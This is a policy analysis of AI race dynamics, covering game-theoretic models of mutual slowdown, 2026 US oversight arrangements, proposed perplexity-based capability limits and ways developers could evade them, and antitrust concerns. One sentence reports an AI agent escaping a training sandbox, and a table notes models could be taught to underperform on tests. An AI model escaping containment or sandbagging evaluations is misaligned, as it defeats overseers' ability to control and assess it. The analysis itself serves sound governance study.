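### The fear of slowing down alone

The table shows this fear as a game between two developers, A and B. The first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B. The numbers are invented, and only their order and rough size matter.

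| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers do best when both slow down. But if A expects B to race, A does better by racing too, because it gets 2 from racing and 0 from slowing down. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman see between the United States and China.

If A thinks B will slow down with probability q, slowing down is worth 4q to A on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, so slowing down is better only if q is above two-thirds. With more developers, A has to be surer of each one. If there are six, and one racer is enough to spoil the slowdown for the rest, A has to be about 92% sure that each of the other five will slow down.

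Verification reduces how much A needs to trust B before slowing down. Suppose that when one developer races alone, inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it early enough for the other to start racing again, which leaves both with 2. Slowing down alone is then worth 1 on average instead of 0, and racing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 3. A now needs to be only 40% sure that B will slow down too.

Penalties also help. If anyone who races loses 1 point, then even without inspections, A needs to be only about 33% sure that B will slow down for slowing down to be A's better choice. If racers lose more than 2 points, A should slow down whatever B does.

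Some developers may want to win so much that they value racing alone at 5. Such a developer would race even if it were certain that its rival would slow down, so trust alone would achieve nothing. A penalty of more than 1 point would change its mind. So would the 50% chance of being caught, which cuts the value of racing alone to 3.5, less than the 4 from slowing down together. It therefore matters a great deal whether companies that call for a slowdown fear losing or hope to win, and outsiders can't easily tell.

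Developers who agree to slow down take less risk if they have a large lead over everyone outside the agreement. The two developers in the table can each get their 4 points only if no third developer overtakes them while they slow down.

### Stopping alone or together

OpenAI has already tried a short pause by itself. In September it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Constantin reported that OpenAI says this came "at a real competitive cost". The company still had the second-ranked model in the world by 17 November, so a developer can evidently stay competitive after a brief pause, though it might not after a pause of a year.

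In October 2026 Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, argued against one company stopping alone. He supports a plan in which the leading companies use a joint lead to work on safety.

Suppose company A is one month ahead of company B, and B is five months ahead of everyone else. If A stops alone, B overtakes it after a month, and the world's most capable AI then belongs to a company that chose not to stop. If A and B stop together, they have five months before anyone catches up with B. If they slow to half speed instead, they have ten months, because their lead shrinks by only half a month each month. Such a joint pause or slowdown would be a private version of the AI Futures Project's Plan C, in which the United States uses its lead over China to work on safety.

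The size of the American companies' joint lead is uncertain. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind American models in general ability but five months behind at hacking. The American companies also have unreleased models that are better than the ones they sell. In December Anthropic published results for three unreleased models, and the one from November was well ahead of Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Chinese developers might also advance more slowly if they had no new American models to copy.

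Even so, the companies would probably have only months. That might be enough to fix known security problems or test a model properly, but it would be very little time to discover how to control superintelligence. The race would then resume with the companies closer together than before.

A joint pause also needs verification. A passage in *Akash's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that anyone who continues in secret could take the lead. It adds that a credible pause needs to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes. Governments have verified arms agreements before, but building the necessary equipment and trust took decades.

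Another weakness of Alexander's argument against stopping alone is that every company can use it. If they all carry on because a less careful rival would otherwise win, they end up in the bottom right-hand corner of the table. A company could avoid this by publicly promising to stop if certain named rivals also stop. It would lose nothing if the rivals refused, and they could no longer use the excuse that nobody else is willing. A company that stopped alone might also shock a government into acting, but that would be a large gamble.

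### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions.

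If rivals believed the promise, they would have much less to fear. A careful leader could slow down without worrying that OpenAI would overtake it. But the promise would also merge two projects into one, with all the dangers of a single project.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by its charter's promise. Altman has promised to resist control by a handful of companies and insisted that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors, which suggests it may not. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* found that the company's April 2026 principles used much softer language about how close advanced AI is, which matters because the promise applies only when somebody is close to AGI.

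The wording leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is safety-conscious and likely to succeed. Anthropic's best public model is now slightly ahead of OpenAI's, and Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful, yet the two companies are competing as hard as ever. A rival would therefore be unwise to rely on OpenAI's help.

### What the companies accepted in 2026

Three American arrangements from 2026 might have supplied the missing verification and penalties. So far, all of them are voluntary or still being planned.

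| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they do | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Developers that choose to | Give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release | No penalty for staying out |
| September accord | Six companies | Set up internal controls, audits and board oversight | No legal penalty |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Follow standards for testing, reporting incidents and certifying auditors | Not yet announced |

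President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June. On 21 May he had rejected a stronger draft hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)). The order told the Treasury and two security agencies to design secret tests of hacking ability and decide which models were powerful enough to be covered, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* explains that the order expressly cannot be used to create a licence or permit for AI models.

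Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that the framework could still lead to more substantial federal oversight. Developers also have reason to cooperate because the government has other powers, which it used later in June to restrict access to Anthropic's newest models. But pre-release reviews don't cover models that a company never releases. A developer that kept its best AI to itself, as Cotra fears, could cooperate fully with the reviews and still use that AI to gain power.

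The September accord covers more of the companies' internal operations. Its signatories agreed to four layers of controls and audits, including internal audits, independent audits and scrutiny by each company's board. These commitments are morally binding, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the White House meeting, and that the government is considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

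An honest audit could reveal a secret loyalty or a badly protected model. But a board can usually keep an embarrassing audit private, and a chief executive who controls the board has little to fear from its scrutiny. The accord also doesn't commit anyone to slow down, so a company could honour all of it and still race.

The Standards Authority is the most ambitious of the three. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027. They are modelling it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

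Without federal oversight, the Standards Authority would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which a federal agency supervises. A broker that FINRA expels generally can't stay in that business. A developer that left the Standards Authority could keep selling AI, with some damage to its reputation. In terms of the game, the authority could improve verification, but its penalties would be weak unless large customers or insurers refused to deal with companies outside it.

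None of the three arrangements binds Chinese developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic was taking. A law could impose penalties on developers in the United States, but restraining foreign developers would still require a treaty or some other form of pressure.

### A limit on capability

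All these arrangements concern how companies behave, but in November OpenAI proposed limiting the AI itself. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested shared limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Altman and Brockman adopted the idea a week later. They wrote that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but they did not say where the first limit should be.

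Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model in pre-training gives the word that actually comes next the probability p, its loss for that word is −log p. The overall loss L is the average over N words, and perplexity is e raised to that power:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ), perplexity = e^L

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were always choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Loss and perplexity rise and fall together, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

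Loss has advantages as a yardstick. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that loss has remained informative, whereas many tests of AI become useless once models get nearly everything right. Researchers can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, so a developer could see a limit approaching and stop before building the dangerous model. With a test of finished models, the developer would find out only after building it.

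Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not measure what models learn in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they practise tasks and are rewarded for success. Developers can change a model's loss by altering how they train or test it. A limit on pre-training would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

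The figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives from Kaplan's article illustrate the first drawback. The right-hand column is a general index of capability.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.90, the agreement would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable.

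*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how a developer could cheat on such a limit. A model can be extremely capable without using the letter Z. If it gives Z a probability of zero, its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, since −log 0 is infinite, so the model looks incapable. Anyone would notice that trick, but a developer could hide a subtler one in its training data or in how it divides text into pieces. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to see what it can do.

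Larsen and colleagues also warn that researchers can keep discovering better methods without using them while the limit is in force, and that a thief or a company that broke the agreement could then use them all at once. After a year under the limit, a year's worth of progress might arrive in a single training run. They would therefore also restrict research on pre-training methods, though this research would be harder to police than the training runs.

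They still support the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. They argue that even a flawed limit would delay at least some dangerous models, and that developers could improve it later. This is persuasive if the first limit leads to better ones, but less so if governments and the public treat it as sufficient and lose interest.

### Why the yardstick matters so much

A developer can be penalized only if somebody can show that it broke the rule. If it can plausibly claim that its model is within the limit, its rivals must either punish a company that may be innocent or ignore a possible breach. They will probably ignore it, and everybody will know that. Whether the limit can be enforced therefore depends largely on which measure it uses.

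Each possible measure gives inspectors a different problem:

| What the limit covers | What inspectors need | How a developer could gain ability within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | The model as it was after pre-training, and a shared set of texts | More reinforcement learning |
| Training compute | Records of chips and electricity | Better training methods |
| Test scores | The finished model | Teach the model to do badly on the tests |
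| AI's share of AI research | Access to staff and internal systems | Count the work differently |

Compute looks like the easiest to verify, since chips are physical objects. But 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, and many used far fewer. A limit of 10²⁶ would therefore have missed most of the models Anthropic released, even though its models are among the best in the world, and Aguirre's proposed training limit is ten times higher.

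Developers can't currently compare their perplexity scores because each company measures loss with its own code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily solve this with a shared set of texts. Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning is harder to answer. Anthropic wants to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A combination would be harder to cheat, but it would give companies more to argue about. If a model exceeded one limit and stayed within two others, somebody would have to decide whether the developer could continue.

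Measuring AI's effect on research also requires outsiders to see a company's secrets. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its internal risk teams (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early attempt, showed how difficult this is. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster.

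That is a legitimate concern, and METR was free to disclose that the removals had happened. But OpenAI and Google aren't allowed to see what was removed, so they have to trust METR's judgement. That may be enough for a modest agreement, but a company asked to give up a chance of dominating the industry would probably want better proof that its competitors were doing the same.

### Agreements that protect the leaders

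An agreement between AI companies to hold back may also be illegal. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to delay better models, a court might treat this like an agreement between manufacturers to produce less.

AI companies that agree to limit competition might break antitrust law even if their aim is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because the law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. If AI companies argued that competition made their models unsafe, a court could reject that defence too.

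The risk depends on what the companies agree to. Shared methods of testing models or reporting accidents are much easier to defend than a shared limit on how good a product may be. Pachocki's version may be safer than a formal pact, because each company could adopt the limit on its own. But regulators could still be suspicious if competitors publicly invited one another to hold back and then all did so.

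Governments can remove most of this antitrust risk. Congress could pass an exemption, and the Defense Production Act already lets the president approve some voluntary agreements between companies and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The power to approve agreements would also give the president influence over their terms. A president could approve a pact that suited a favoured company and leave its rivals exposed to lawsuits.

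Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to go public. A company in first place has an interest in rules that preserve the current ranking. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or seeking regulation for its own benefit.

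Whether a pact protects the leader depends on its design. If every company agrees to improve its models at half the usual speed, the leader stays ahead for longer. If they agree on a fixed ceiling on capability, the leader has to wait there while the others catch up. A ceiling is therefore a better safeguard against domination by one project, but it is harder for the leader to accept.

The cost of safety rules can also protect large companies from new competitors. In an earlier dispute about the race with China, Alexander estimated that proposed American rules would add only 1–2% to developers' costs. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* questions how he measured this, and cites a comparison of about $25 million for testing with $25 billion for training runs. Testing at that price would take 0.1% of the largest developers' training budget, but 10% of a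 newcomer's $250 million budget. Regulators could exempt newcomers until their models approached the frontier, but they would then need a reliable way to tell when that had happened, which is the same measurement problem that OpenAI and Anthropic have yet to solve.
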